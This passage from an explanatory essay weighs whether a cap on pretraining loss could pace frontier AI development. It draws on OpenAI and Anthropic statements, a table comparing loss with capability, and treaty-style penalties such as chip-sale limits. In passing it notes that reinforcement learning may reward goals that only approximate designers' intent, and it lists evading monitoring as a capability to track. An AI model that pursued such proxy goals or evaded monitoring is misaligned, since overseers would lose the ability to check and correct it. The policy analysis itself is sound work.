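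According to OpenAI's figures, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Companies could agree not to go below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want safeguards in place before each step up.

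Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that reflects better training methods as well as more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who considers it much better than computing power alone for this reason. But the link between a loss of 0.76 and new mathematics became clear only after OpenAI had built the model. Nobody can yet say which abilities will appear at 0.70, or whether they will be dangerous. An agreed perplexity limit would therefore be easy to see, but nobody would know how far it was from the safety threshold.

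Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The biggest is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives these examples, with a general index of capability in the last column:

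| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but was less capable than o1 and o3, which had more reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its loss by adjusting its training or the format of the test. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. Finally, a limit would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. That concern fits Marklund and colleagues' earlier argument, since reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a goal that may only approximate what its designers want.

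Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best ones did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. In the running example, if the gain doubled with each fixed amount of progress, the developer would go ahead after 6.4 years instead of 3.3. The true delay could be shorter, because companies under a limit would put more effort into methods it did not restrict. Ivanov is also unsure that the result applies to the most advanced models.

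Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would be harder to game than a single number, but it would give companies more to disagree about when deciding whether one of them had crossed a limit.

### Penalties at an agreed line

Even a perfect measure would not restore the coordination that Barrett describes. In his model, countries stop at a known threshold because crossing it brings catastrophe. If developers agreed on a limit, one that went slightly past it would probably suffer nothing, since the real threshold might be much further on. Each developer would therefore be tempted to exceed the limit, even knowing where it was.

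Barrett and Dannenberg suggest tying a different loss to the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out of it. As long as enough others joined, a country lost more from the trade restrictions than it gained by staying out, so joining was in its own interest. Technical standards can have a similar effect if they become more useful as more countries adopt them, as happened with rules for oil tankers.

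Governments could apply the same idea to AI by selling advanced chips only to developers that stayed within the agreed limit. A developer would then be certain to lose access to chips at a known point, even though the true safety threshold remained uncertain. Like other penalties, this one would fail if the developer no longer needed the chips or had enough to gain from exceeding the limit.
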